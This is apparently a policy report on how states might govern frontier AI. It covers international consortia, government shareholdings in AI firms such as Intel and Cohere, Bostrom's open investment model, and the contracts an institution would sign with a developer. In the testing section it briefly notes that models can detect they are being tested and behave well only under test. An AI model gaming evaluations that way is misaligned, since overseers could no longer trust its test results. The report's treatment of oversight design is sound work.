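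MacAskill proposes that a small group of democracies agree among themselves before approaching the United States. Some governments have cooperated on AI without the United States. Their September statement on international oversight also called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Shared ownership would require much more money and trust than a joint statement.

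### A single public laboratory, or a consortium with companies

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train the most advanced models. Its members would ban such training everywhere else and require cloud companies to enforce the ban. Private companies would have no part in frontier development but could still build narrow systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud.

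MAGIC would employ its own researchers in a highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would first try to build systems that were as capable as existing models and that they could prove safe. They would increase capabilities only if they succeeded. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023), which repeats the proposal, argues that the consortium could be this cautious because the worldwide limit on computing would prevent any competitor from overtaking it.

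MAGIC would be open to every country, and its first supporters might include both the United States and China. This makes it much more inclusive than MacAskill's or Belfield's plan, at least formally. But wide access makes secrets harder to keep, so Hausenloy and colleagues suggest letting many countries join the ban while only a few selected experts work on the most advanced research. Members would share the benefits equitably.

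Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify the members' shares or voting weights in the consortium, and they leave aside whether the ban is politically feasible. These gaps matter more in MAGIC than in a project that competes with private companies, because a country that disagreed with the consortium could not turn to another developer. The members' votes would decide which advanced AI anyone in the world could have.

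Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposes a consortium that states would manage democratically. Existing developers would contribute staff, expertise and part of their intellectual property. In return, they would receive a share of the consortium's revenue, backed by long-term purchasing agreements, and permanent access to its core technology. They could continue to develop and sell their own products within safety limits. Private investors might receive shares without votes.

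This offers companies more than an ordinary contract would, and could give the consortium technology that would otherwise take years to develop. But the proposal doesn't explain how to value each company's contribution. A developer with a much better model than its rivals would want a much larger share of the revenue, and could withhold its best methods until it got one. The first seven companies and states to join would also receive temporary advantages in decision-making. This could attract early members, but it is hard to reconcile with democratic management by states.

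The finances are harder to believe. The Initiative wants at least $15 billion to start and expects the amount to grow fivefold to tenfold each year unless more efficient technology appears. After two years of such growth, the laboratory would need $375 billion to $1.5 trillion, but it hopes to become financially independent in three or four years. In 2024 the Initiative was still looking for early investments of $50,000 to $300,000. It had held talks with diplomats and companies but described the project as at an early stage.

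The Initiative also cites the Baruch Plan of 1946 as an encouraging precedent and says the plan nearly achieved its goals. However, the Soviet Union rejected international ownership from the beginning.

### Should the United States have control?

The best argument for an American majority is that the realistic alternative may be even more American control. The United States can develop frontier AI through its own companies without asking its allies. If it refuses to join a project in which others can outvote it, offering equal shares would do little for the allies. They would then be better off in a project with an American majority that lets them stop an unsafe release or check that a model isn't loyal to one president than in an arrangement where they learn about such problems only afterwards.

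An American majority would also let the project act quickly. If managers needed votes from nine governments to replace a contractor or fix a security weakness, they might lose the lead meant to give them time for safety. Intelsat worked under an American majority, and the allies later got better terms.

However, control over AI could make later bargaining much less equal. When Intelsat's members renegotiated in 1969, they had roughly the same governments and armies as before. If the project's AI gave the United States a decisive military or economic lead, it would have little reason to give up its majority when the interim treaty ended. Half the data centres, and probably the contractor, would also be on US territory. The allies' formal right to negotiate new terms might then give them very little leverage.

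MacAskill and Hadshar think that involving several governments would protect the project if one became authoritarian, because the others could oppose that government. An American majority weakens this protection if the United States itself becomes authoritarian, which is the case where it matters most. Democracies are also less resistant to authoritarianism than the plan might suggest. In a survey of 24 countries that they cite, 31% of people in the countries most likely to join the project thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 64% across all the countries surveyed.

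Some of MacAskill's colleagues doubt that a single project is desirable. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power, though it describes the overall balance as very unclear. MacAskill has also become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote his plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less explosively than he feared and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to work out how to make AI do what people intend, both of which would make a monopoly less necessary.

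Belfield's comparison of private, national and allied projects is more favourable to the allied one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and several of the high ones assume that allies can restrain the United States. If the United States only has to consult them, the allied project becomes more feasible but also more like the national project, which he ranks lower.

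The case for American control is strongest for everyday management and much weaker for deploying a model, changing whom it obeys or rewriting the treaty, because these last three decisions are rare and could be impossible to reverse. MacAskill's main text handles this difference reasonably well by letting the United States manage the project but requiring five other founders to agree to major decisions. His draft treaty omits the founders' vote, so it would give the United States control over both management and major decisions from the first day, with its allies expected to help fund the project.

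## Public shareholdings in AI companies that remain private

States that can't agree on a joint AI project could still buy shares in existing companies without first negotiating a treaty. The companies would keep running themselves. The United States took a stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Canada promised to invest in the AI developer Cohere in 2026. India has reportedly been interested in a stake in the domestic developer Sarvam.

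All of these shareholdings are national, and no international body is known to own part of an AI company. The national cases are still useful because they show what a public shareholder can get even when it can also tax and regulate the company.

### What a share gives its holder

A shareholder is entitled to a fraction of whatever the company pays out, usually as dividends. The directors decide whether to pay any. Until they do, shareholders can profit only by selling shares that have risen in price.

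Most shares also carry votes. Shareholders elect the directors and approve a few large changes, such as a merger, but they don't normally vote on how to test a model or when to release it. A government with a large shareholding may be able to choose a director, either by winning the vote or by contract. That director owes a duty to the company rather than to the government, and usually can't share confidential information with ministers without permission. A government that wants safety test results or security reports therefore needs a separate right to information.

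A golden share gives its holder a veto over particular company decisions, however small the holder's stake. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a golden share that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could let its holder block the sale of the developer's model weights or a change of control.

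A government can lose much of the influence its ordinary shares carry even if it keeps all of them. Suppose it owns 5% of a developer worth $1.4 trillion, a stake worth $70 billion. The developer then raises money by selling new shares to other investors, who end up with 20% of the company. The table also shows what happens if the founders own 10% of the original shares and each of their shares carries ten votes.

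| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of the company | $1.4 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Government's share | 5% | 4% |
| Value of that share | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| Government's votes if all shares carry one vote | 5% | 4% |
| Government's votes if founders have ten per share | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Founders' votes in that case | 52.6% | 46.5% |

The government's stake keeps its value, because the company now has $350 billion of the new investors' cash, but the government's share of the votes falls. To stay at 5%, it would have to buy 5% of the new shares for $17.5 billion, and make a similar purchase every time the company raised more. The terms for the seabed Enterprise's free share appear to protect it from such dilution, but ordinary shares have no such protection.

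The founders' extra votes matter more than the dilution. Before the sale, they can win any ordinary vote with a tenth of the shares, so it makes little difference whether the government has 2.6% of the votes or 5%. A public investor should therefore check who can already outvote the rest before it pays for votes.

### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the most developed case for relying on shares. It concerns AGI capable enough to profoundly affect the economy, the labour market and national security. In Bostrom's model, one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by the host government, and people, funds and governments worldwide can buy shares in those companies. He describes this as roughly the present situation with some improvements, and says he doesn't have great confidence in it but wants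 people to be able to compare it with other plans.

The version with several companies is close to what exists now. In the version with one, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp, governments would help a single company get far ahead. They could subsidise it, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips and let it buy those competitors without antitrust objections. The company could then slow down at a dangerous point without losing its lead. Bostrom takes no position on which version is better.

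Foreign governments, including those the United States regards as rivals, could each buy perhaps up to 20% of AGI Corp. He hopes that a share of the profits and some say in the company would make rivals less desperate to win a race or sabotage the leader. He admits that this isn't nearly enough at present to make them abandon their own projects.

The shares could come in three classes with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two could be restricted to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with the most powerful shares going to founders and other key parties. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and says that votes should ideally be widely distributed, but this structure could concentrate them. If 90% of the shares had one vote, 9% had ten and 1% had 1,000, the top 1% would hold about 85% of the votes. A country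 that bought its full 20% of the shares in the lowest class would have 1.7% of the votes.

The company would also need protection from its host government. Bostrom suggests that the American government promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could keep some data centres and model weights abroad, so that a seizure at home would capture only part of the business.

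Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys and send regular signals that the data centres would need to keep running. If any six of nine governments could stop the data centres, they would shut down whenever fewer than four governments sent a signal. He also counts on rich and powerful shareholders to oppose a seizure out of self-interest.

He argues that American property law may protect foreigners better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, leaving the other countries no remedy in American courts. During the Second World War, the United States agreed to continue atomic cooperation with Britain after the war, but ended it by law in 1946. The Constitution, however, requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

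This is a good argument about money, although emergency laws do let the American government freeze foreigners' assets. It is weaker about control, because a foreign government compensated for its shares would still lose its votes and any influence over the model. The American government could also make the shares less valuable by regulating the company, without taking them.

### The inequality estimates

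Bostrom claims that open investment would distribute financial gains and influence more equally than an American government project would. He uses the Gini coefficient to measure inequality, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

For an American project, he assumes that all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. When a fraction of the population shares everything equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 minus that fraction. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so the coefficient is about 0.96.

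He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. Nobody has measured this figure directly. He starts from a published coefficient of 0.889 for global wealth and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. For example, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares and about 35% of all wealth.

Bostrom points out that the comparison favours nationalisation in one respect, because a government project would probably not give every American an equal stake. But his estimate of 0.92 for shares covers all companies, and founders, employees and early investors own much more of an unlisted AI developer than of a typical large company. The figure for today's AI developers is therefore probably above 0.92, and could well be above 0.96. The financial comparison favours open investment only if the companies sell a large part of their shares to the public.

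He argues that taxes would spread the gains further, because governments in several countries would tax the profits and spend the money on their citizens. However, he acknowledges that most of the tax on the company itself would go to the country where it is incorporated. This is one reason other countries might prefer an arrangement like MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI".

The same calculation is less favourable to open investment when the alternative is an international project. MacAskill's nine founding countries have a little over 9% of the world's population. If their citizens shared a project equally, its Gini coefficient would be about 0.91, which is within Bostrom's range for share ownership. Giving some of the returns to other countries would lower it. Bostrom's estimates therefore don't show that open investment would be more equal than a project owned by several countries.

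Shareholders' power is not proportional to their shares, though their dividends roughly are. Founders with 52.6% of the votes can decide every ordinary question, and the other shareholders would have no more power if they divided the remaining 47.4% equally. People who own shares through funds generally leave the voting to the fund's manager, and Bostrom notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. He compares these managers to elected representatives. Investors can move their money to another fund, but they don't have equal votes in choosing managers, as citizens do in choosing representatives.

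The American government would keep its power to stop a release or shut down development, whoever owned the shares, so a coefficient calculated from share ownership leaves this power out. Open investment might still distribute influence better than nationalisation, because a private company and its shareholders could resist the government, but this argument depends on law and politics.

### Objections from readers, and Bostrom's replies

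The paper also appeared on LessWrong, an online forum, where Bostrom answered several critics. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, objected that the model would legitimise enormous fortunes for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made a catastrophe more likely. He said he had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion.

Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, and that moral criticism might be a better response. Governments could still tax the gains, for instance with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the rates didn't approach 100%. This addresses the worry about the size of the fortunes better than the worry about incentives, because more people will risk other people's lives for money if they expect to keep most of it.

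Another reader argued that the people who run a company often benefit at everyone else's expense, and that the builders of a superintelligence might make it favour them over the public and even their own shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials and heads of charities also abuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. He added that under open investment, both the company and the host government can veto a dangerous project, while a government project needs only the government's approval.

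The two vetoes are an advantage over a national project, at least while the company and the government remain independent of each other. But foreign shareholders have neither veto unless they can outvote the founders. Otherwise, they would have to hope that the company or the American government objected to the same things they did.

In a third exchange, a reader pointed out that the model depends on reliable property law and independent companies, and that China offers investors less of both. Bostrom answered that a Chinese version would by definition give foreign investors reasonable assurances, so the objection affects how likely that version is, not how desirable it would be. That is logically correct, but a government deciding whether to invest needs to know how likely those assurances are.

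Some readers wanted to stop AGI development. He agreed that his model wouldn't suit them, because it is meant for comparing ways of developing AGI. It also includes no specific protection against an AI that tries to take power on its own initiative, a danger he says all the governance models share.

### Canada buys and Washington trades

A government can buy a stake, receive it as a gift, take it through a levy, or demand it in exchange for public support. Each method gives the public different rights and makes different people pay.

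Canada chose to buy a stake in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), published on 29 October, reports that the government committed up to C$1.6 billion to the company. Private investors, including the American chipmaker Nvidia and Germany's Schwarz Group, are also putting money into it.

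Canada is paying for its stake in Cohere in stages, and Cohere must report on its commitments. The company has promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there by 2030, keep its Canadian headquarters and incorporation, and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government has not disclosed what percentage it owns, according to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026), but Cohere is valued at C$36 billion. If that valuation includes the new investment and Canada pays the full amount, its stake will be about 4.4%.

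Canada's AI minister says the government's investment in Cohere provides "a seat at the table", according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*. The announced commitments don't include a board seat or a veto, and BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* reports that some experts have criticised the deal's opaque terms. Canada's known influence comes from the promises attached to the money. It will be strongest while the government can still withhold a payment, and may become much weaker after the final payment.

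The US government's stake in Intel shows how a government can exchange support for shares. Under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip factories, the Biden administration had awarded Intel up to $11 billion, of which the company had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025. The Trump administration then withheld the rest. On 7 August Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, because of his business ties to China. Eleven days later, a Commerce Department lawyer offered to release the money in return for about a tenth of the company.

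Intel's notes of the talks became public through a shareholder's lawsuit. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which summarises a WIRED report, the lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the board could refuse, but that refusing would have consequences he couldn't predict. The directors approved the deal within days. The shareholder accuses them of giving in to extortion, while Intel's lawyers say that there was some negotiation and that the deal made the remaining grants available immediately. According to Stan's *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026), a judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

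Intel announced that the US government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. The government got no board seat or right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal* notes that Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, so the stake was worth about $10.7 billion at the market price. The government can also buy another 5% at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. This discourages Intel from selling the factories, because a sale could let the government dilute the other shareholders again, possibly at a very low price.

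The government receives its stake in stages. According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, Intel issued about 275 million shares when it received $5.7 billion and set aside about 159 million more. It releases these as it receives payments for a separate programme that makes chips for the government, and released about 24 million in the nine months to late September 2026. If the programme ends early, the government gets half of the remaining shares without paying any more, and Intel cancels the rest.

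In return for the shares, the US government gave up much of its control over how Intel used the money. The original grants depended on milestones, such as finishing a factory or reaching a production target, but the deal dropped these for the accelerated payments. Particle.news' *U.S. Takes 10% Intel Stake by Converting CHIPS Grants* reports that it also removed conditions on labour, share buybacks and the sharing of excess profits. The government must usually vote its shares as Intel's board recommends.

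The deal has apparently done very well as an investment. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* valued the stake at $67 billion in July 2026. Such a deal would suit a public body that wanted income, but one that wanted a say in what the company built would have been better off with the grant conditions.

The case also complicates Bostrom's argument about property rights. The US government withheld money Intel needed, and the new shares then reduced every other owner's percentage by about a tenth. Because the government didn't confiscate anything, the constitutional rule on compensation offered Intel's owners little obvious protection. Foreign investors in an AI developer could lose part of their influence in the same way.

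### A possible gift and a proposed levy

*OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from July that Sam Altman had suggested giving the American government 5% of OpenAI. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion. Under the same plan, other large developers, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, would put equal stakes into a government fund. It was unclear whether any of them would agree.

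The month before, Trump had said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Artvoice reports that the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake, and that any deal would probably need an act of Congress. No agreement was known as of early December 2026.

A gift of shares costs taxpayers nothing directly. If the company issues new shares for it, the existing owners are diluted, so an investor with 10% ends up with 9.5%. They might accept this if they expect something in return. When OpenAI's offer became public, the government had recently delayed one of OpenAI's models, and the company was under growing political pressure. A regulator that accepts a $42.6 billion gift from a company it supervises will have trouble convincing that company's competitors that it is impartial.

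Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal as a partial nationalisation of the AI industry, with a 50% public share, seats on the companies' boards and dividends for the public. To reach 50% by issuing new shares, a company would have to double its number of shares, which would halve every existing owner's percentage. The public stake in a developer worth $1.4 trillion would be worth $700 billion.

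Half of the voting shares and several directors would give the government much more influence than it has at Intel. Founders with ten votes per share could still outvote it unless the law dealt with share classes. Investors would almost certainly ask the courts whether such a levy was a tax, which Congress may impose, or a taking of property, for which the government must pay. They might also invest less in the next developer if they expected to lose half of it.

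An international institution can buy shares or accept them as a gift, but it can impose a levy only if the host country passes a law allowing it. It can exchange support for shares only if it has something the company needs, such as computing capacity, data or a very large order. The American government could offer Intel money it had already promised and hint at trouble if the company refused. An international body is unlikely to have such leverage over an American developer.

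### When the shareholder is also the regulator

Owning shares in an AI company gives a government that regulates it a financial reason to avoid safety delays. If a government owns 5% of a company worth $1.4 trillion, and the company loses a tenth of its value after the government delays a model, the government's stake falls by $7 billion.

For a host government, though, a small stake adds less to this temptation than it first seems to. The US government already has a strong financial interest in the success of AI companies because it taxes company profits at a federal rate of 21%. On a taxable profit of $100 billion, it would collect $21 billion in tax, while a 5% shareholder would receive at most $3.95 billion of the remainder.

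A government that owns part of one company and regulates its competitors has a conflict of interest. The Los Angeles Times commentary *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) argues that government stakes in chosen companies put others at a disadvantage, even more promising ones. It also cites two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment who warned that an American government investment fund could become a way to reward the president's friends and coerce political support. With AI, a government could delay a competitor's model on safety grounds while the company it partly owned won the customers, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the safety concern was genuine.

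If the government held equal stakes in all the leading developers, as in Altman's plan, it would have no reason to favour one over another. But it would have a reason to protect them all from new competitors and from customers who wanted lower prices. A developer that refused to hand over shares might also expect harsher treatment, so equal stakes are a good remedy only if developers can't get better regulatory treatment by handing over shares.

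Passive ownership, as at Intel, prevents the government from using its votes to run the company. However, the government still has a financial interest in the company, and managers gain a large shareholder that usually has to support them. A government can also give its shares to a separate public body. Canada negotiated its Cohere investment through a state-owned corporation, and it is setting up a C$25 billion fund that may buy shares in AI companies if they are Canadian, according to Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027*. A separate body keeps daily investment decisions away from the regulator, but it and the regulator ultimately answer to the same cabinet.

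Bostrom thinks AI may advance too fast for ordinary regulation, so the government would need regular meetings with the company, representatives inside it or a permanent oversight board. The more closely the government is involved, the more assurance the other shareholders will need that it won't take over. For this reason, he regards a government's golden share as a mild form of nationalisation. His two vetoes also become less independent if the host government is a large shareholder, because a company is less likely to resist a government that helps choose its directors.

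Combining these remedies would probably work better than using any one alone. A public fund could hold equal, non-voting stakes in all the main developers and publish its terms, while a regulator with its own budget and fixed-term leaders made the safety decisions. Income from the shares should go to the fund or directly to citizens, so that the regulator's budget never depends on it. The fund would give up voting influence, but small stakes provide little of that.

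### What an international holder would gain and lose

An international fund would have some advantages over a national one. No single government could use its votes to reward friends or punish critics, and small countries could combine their money into a stake large enough for managers to notice. Citizens of countries without an AI industry would receive some of the profits. If the fund only held shares, it would also be less exposed to the conflict between owning and regulating. Its members would still regulate AI products in their own countries, but a French regulator would have little reason to protect a company if France indirectly owned less than 1% of it.

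An international institution that owned shares in AI developers and also regulated them would have a stronger conflict of interest than the US government has, because it could not tax the developers and its shares would be its only financial interest in them. If dividends paid for its staff, inspectors could lose their jobs because of a strict decision. The International Seabed Authority has a similar difficulty, since it regulates deep-sea mining and the Enterprise, one of its own organs, is meant to do such mining.

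The fund could also choose whether its money helped to speed up AI. When an investor buys new shares, the company receives the money and can spend it on a larger training run. When an investor buys existing shares on the stock market, the money goes to the previous owner. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that countries buy only existing shares for this reason. Large purchases could still raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money later. A fund that bought only existing shares would also have less to bargain with, because a company has no reason to make promises to someone who is buying from a third party.

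Foreign governments also face legal limits. Bostrom explains that an American committee reviews foreign investments and can block a controlling stake, and sometimes a significant minority one. It can also impose conditions, which in the defence industry may cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. If the United States treated frontier AI the same way, an international fund might be allowed to own shares worth tens of billions of dollars but receive only the information that the company makes public.

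Even without such limits, owning shares in a developer would not entitle the fund's members to access the developer's models, just as Iran's stake in Eurodif did not entitle it to uranium. Avcioglu reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models to comply with an American export control directive. A 5% shareholder could not have prevented this. The best time for the fund to negotiate a contract for access is before it invests.

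## The contract between the institution and the developer

Owning shares in a developer doesn't entitle an institution to use its models, so an institution that wanted a model built would depend mainly on its contract with the developer. Evidence about the terms of such a contract comes from economic theory and from contracts for other things, including navigation satellites, a detention centre and AI for the American military.

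The institution has to sign the contract before anyone knows what the frontier model will be able to do. Developers can predict fairly well how much a model's average error will fall as training compute grows, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities will appear. Any contract will therefore leave out some things that turn out to matter.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every situation that could arise. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) used this idea to work out when a government should hire a contractor rather than use its own employees.

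In their model, a contractor provides a basic service at an agreed price, then chooses how much effort *e* to put into cutting costs. That effort saves *c(e)* but reduces quality by *b(e)*. Both sides can see the damage but can't prove it to a court, so the contract can't prohibit it.

If effort is counted in money, society gains *c(e)* − *b(e)* − *e*. The gain is largest where *c′(e)* − *b′(e)* = 1, the point at which the savings from one more dollar of effort, minus the damage, equal one dollar. The contractor keeps the savings and doesn't pay for the damage, so it increases its effort until *c′(e)* = 1. Because further savings become harder to find as effort increases, the contractor puts more effort into cutting costs than is best for society.

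Suppose the contract leaves out safety, and a developer can save money by shortening tests and hiring less experienced evaluators. In millions of dollars, effort *e* on these cuts costs the developer *e*, saves it *c(e)* = 20√*e* and does *b(e)* = *e* of damage. Society gains most at *e* = 25, where the saving from one more unit of effort, minus the damage, equals the cost of that effort (10/√*e* − 1 = 1). The developer would save $100 million, spend $25 million on effort and do $25 million of damage, so society would gain $50 million. But the developer gains most at *e* = 100, where 10/√*e* = 1, because it doesn't bear the damage. It would then save $200 million, spend $100 million on effort and do $100 million of damage, so society would gain nothing. The developer's own gain would rise from $75 million to $100 million.

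However, a contractor also has a stronger reason to innovate than an employee does. Let β(*i*) be the value of the improvement that comes from effort *i*. The contractor has to negotiate payment for an improvement and, in the model, gets half its value. It therefore increases its effort only until β′(*i*)/2 = 1, while the socially optimal effort is where β′(*i*) = 1.

A government employee needs permission for both improvements and cost cuts. The government won't agree to a harmful cut, so he has to take the damage into account. But the government can replace him and keep some of his ideas. If it could get half of their value without him, he would get only a quarter of the gain from his efforts. The table compares the three outcomes if β(*i*) = 40√*i*.

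| $ million | Net gain from cutting costs | Net gain from innovation | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best for society | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Private contractor | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Government employee | 32 | 175 | 207 |

The contractor does better in this example because innovation is so valuable. If the same effort produced half as much improvement, the contractor's total would be $75 million and the employee's $75.75 million. The government should do the work itself if the improvement would be that small or smaller.

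Hart and colleagues think private companies should usually build weapons, because innovation matters a great deal and a contract can require a weapon to meet performance targets. They think governments should conduct foreign policy themselves, because a government often changes its mind and would have to pay a contractor extra each time. Developing a frontier model is like building weapons in that innovation is valuable, but like conducting foreign policy in that the buyer will often want something nobody foresaw.

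Two of the model's assumptions probably make contracting look safer for AI than it is. In the model, cutting costs never does more damage than it saves, but skipping one test of a powerful AI system could do far more damage than it saves. The model's buyer can also see a loss of quality, even without being able to prove it, while an AI institution might not notice one until after release. Competition could help, since Hart and colleagues show that contractors have the right incentives when customers can judge quality and choose among many suppliers. But there are few frontier developers, and safety is hard for customers to judge.

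### Choosing one developer or several

If a training run costs $10 billion, hiring two developers to do one each costs $20 billion. Hiring only one saves $10 billion but leaves the institution with no alternative if the developer asks for more money halfway through. The institution could instead pay three developers to train small models, then choose one for the full run and pay another to check its work. The small models would show how well each team works, but not what the large model will be able to do.

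Governments that contribute money will also want work for their own companies. The European Space Agency (ESA) openly accepts this. It divides each member's share of the contracts by its share of the contributions and aims for a ratio of one. A country that pays 10% and receives 6% of the work has a ratio of 0.6, so ESA tries to direct more contracts to its industry. This gives governments a reason to keep paying, but nationality then influences the choice of supplier. Intelsat considered members' quotas only when bids were equally good.

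Such a rule could work for data centres, security and testing, which an institution can divide among countries. Dividing the training of a single model among national companies would be much riskier, because one team has to make thousands of connected technical decisions.

National interests can disrupt the choice of a contractor, and competition can disappear, as happened with Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. The European Union planned to give a private consortium a concession to deploy and run the satellites. The consortium was to invest its own money and recover it from users or from public payments for keeping the service available.

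According to the European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009), disagreements among ESA's members about their industrial shares had already delayed the start of development. Three consortia then competed for the concession. One withdrew in the summer of 2004, and the other two proposed merging instead of competing. The Galileo Joint Undertaking, the public body that ran the competition, agreed to the merger in June 2005.

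For the rest of that year, governments argued about which companies should belong to the merged consortium and where its headquarters and control centres should go. Negotiations began in January 2006, produced a non-binding outline in November, and stalled early in 2007. The European Union then decided to pay for the whole system itself.

The auditors concluded that the partnership was badly prepared and unrealistic. The Joint Undertaking wasn't a strong manager, largely for reasons outside its control, and the European Commission didn't take the lead either. Member states held up decisions to protect their own industries, and their compromises caused delays and raised costs. The merger probably weakened the public side's bargaining position, but an unrealistic partnership might have failed even with two bidders.

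Private companies continued to build Galileo after the concession collapsed. In 2008 the Commission sought suppliers for six separate packages of work, including the satellites, launches and ground control. The system offered its first services in 2016, about eight years later than planned. An AI institution could divide its purchases in the same way, and it should forbid bidders to merge without its consent. It would also need a plan in case only one bidder remained.

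### Specifying the system and paying for it

An institution could specify what goes into developing a model, such as the amount of training compute or the number of experienced safety staff. Auditors can check these, but a developer could provide them and still produce a poor model. The institution could specify test scores instead, but the developer would then have a reason to train the model for those tests. A test that was hard when the parties signed the contract might also be easy for every model by the time of delivery.

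Safety requirements are harder to write than other requirements because they concern what a model must never do, and nobody can test every possible request. It may therefore be better for the contract to specify a procedure. The developer would train the model in stages and save a copy after each stage. The institution would test that copy before deciding whether to continue and what to aim for next. The contract should set hourly rates or a pricing formula for changes in advance, because otherwise the developer could charge a high price for each change.

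Suppose the institution and the developer expect a training run to cost $8 billion and agree on a fixed price of $9 billion. If the run costs $12 billion, the developer loses $3 billion. It will look for savings, most easily in whatever the contract doesn't mention. It may also ask for more money or abandon the work. Intelsat's fixed prices worked because engineers had already flown similar satellites.

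Under a cost-plus contract, the institution could reimburse the developer's costs and add a fee of 10%. The developer would earn $800 million on a training run that cost $8 billion and $1.2 billion on one that cost $12 billion, so it would profit from overspending. Hart and colleagues note that cost-plus payment made American private hospitals extremely expensive, and that the later change to fixed fees increased concern about the quality of care. A flat fee of $800 million on top of costs would remove the reward for overspending. The developer would still have little reason to economise, but that is partly an advantage, since it might otherwise save money by cutting back on safety.

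If the institution pays the developer after each milestone, it can end the project before spending its whole budget. But a developer that isn't paid until its model passes the next test loses money whenever it pauses to investigate something dangerous. The contract should therefore cover the developer's basic costs during a safety pause, up to a limit so that the developer can't profit from waiting.

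The contract would probably work best with fixed prices for familiar things, such as buildings, and reimbursed costs plus a flat fee for training. The institution could hold back part of the fee until the model had been in use for a year or two. It would need auditors who understood computing costs, especially if the developer bought computing from its own parent company.

Galileo also shows the danger of expecting a private partner to take risks it can't control. Under the original plan, the public would pay €1.8 billion of the €3.33 billion cost. By 2007 the estimate was €5.58 billion, all to be paid by the public. The European Court of Auditors reports that the Commission later admitted that its assumptions about transferring market and design risks "may have been optimistic". Galileo's basic signal was meant to be free, like that of GPS, so a private owner would have had to earn money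 from more specialised services or from public payments.

### Testing and acceptance

The institution needs its own testers, because the developer has a financial interest in passing the tests. This conflict of interest would be worse if the developer also managed the project, as COMSAT managed Intelsat. The testers would need access to the training records and to the copies of the model saved during training, since a finished model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and some models can detect that they are being tested.

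Putting inspectors on the contractor's premises isn't enough. In the 1990s a company called ESMOR ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the American immigration service. It won the contract by bidding much less than a competitor, partly because it planned to pay lower wages. As Hart and colleagues recount, the contract specified the types of worker ESMOR should hire, but it hired people who had previously guarded warehouses and failed to provide the required training. ESMOR told its guards not to share information with the government officials on site, and encouraged the immigration service to reassign an official who had complained. In June 1995 the detainees rioted, and the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

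The company broke its contract in some respects, and the immigration service didn't do all it could to enforce it. An AI institution could also have trouble enforcing its contract if its inspectors depended on the developer for desks, computer accounts and explanations. Inspectors should be able to see the records without asking the developer, and only the institution should be able to reassign inspectors.

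Acceptance means the buyer agrees the contractor has delivered what it promised, which usually releases the final payment. The institution should accept one exact set of weights, which it can identify with a digital fingerprint. Any later change to the model would need a new test. The contract should give the testers a minimum amount of time and let an independent panel settle disputes about the results.

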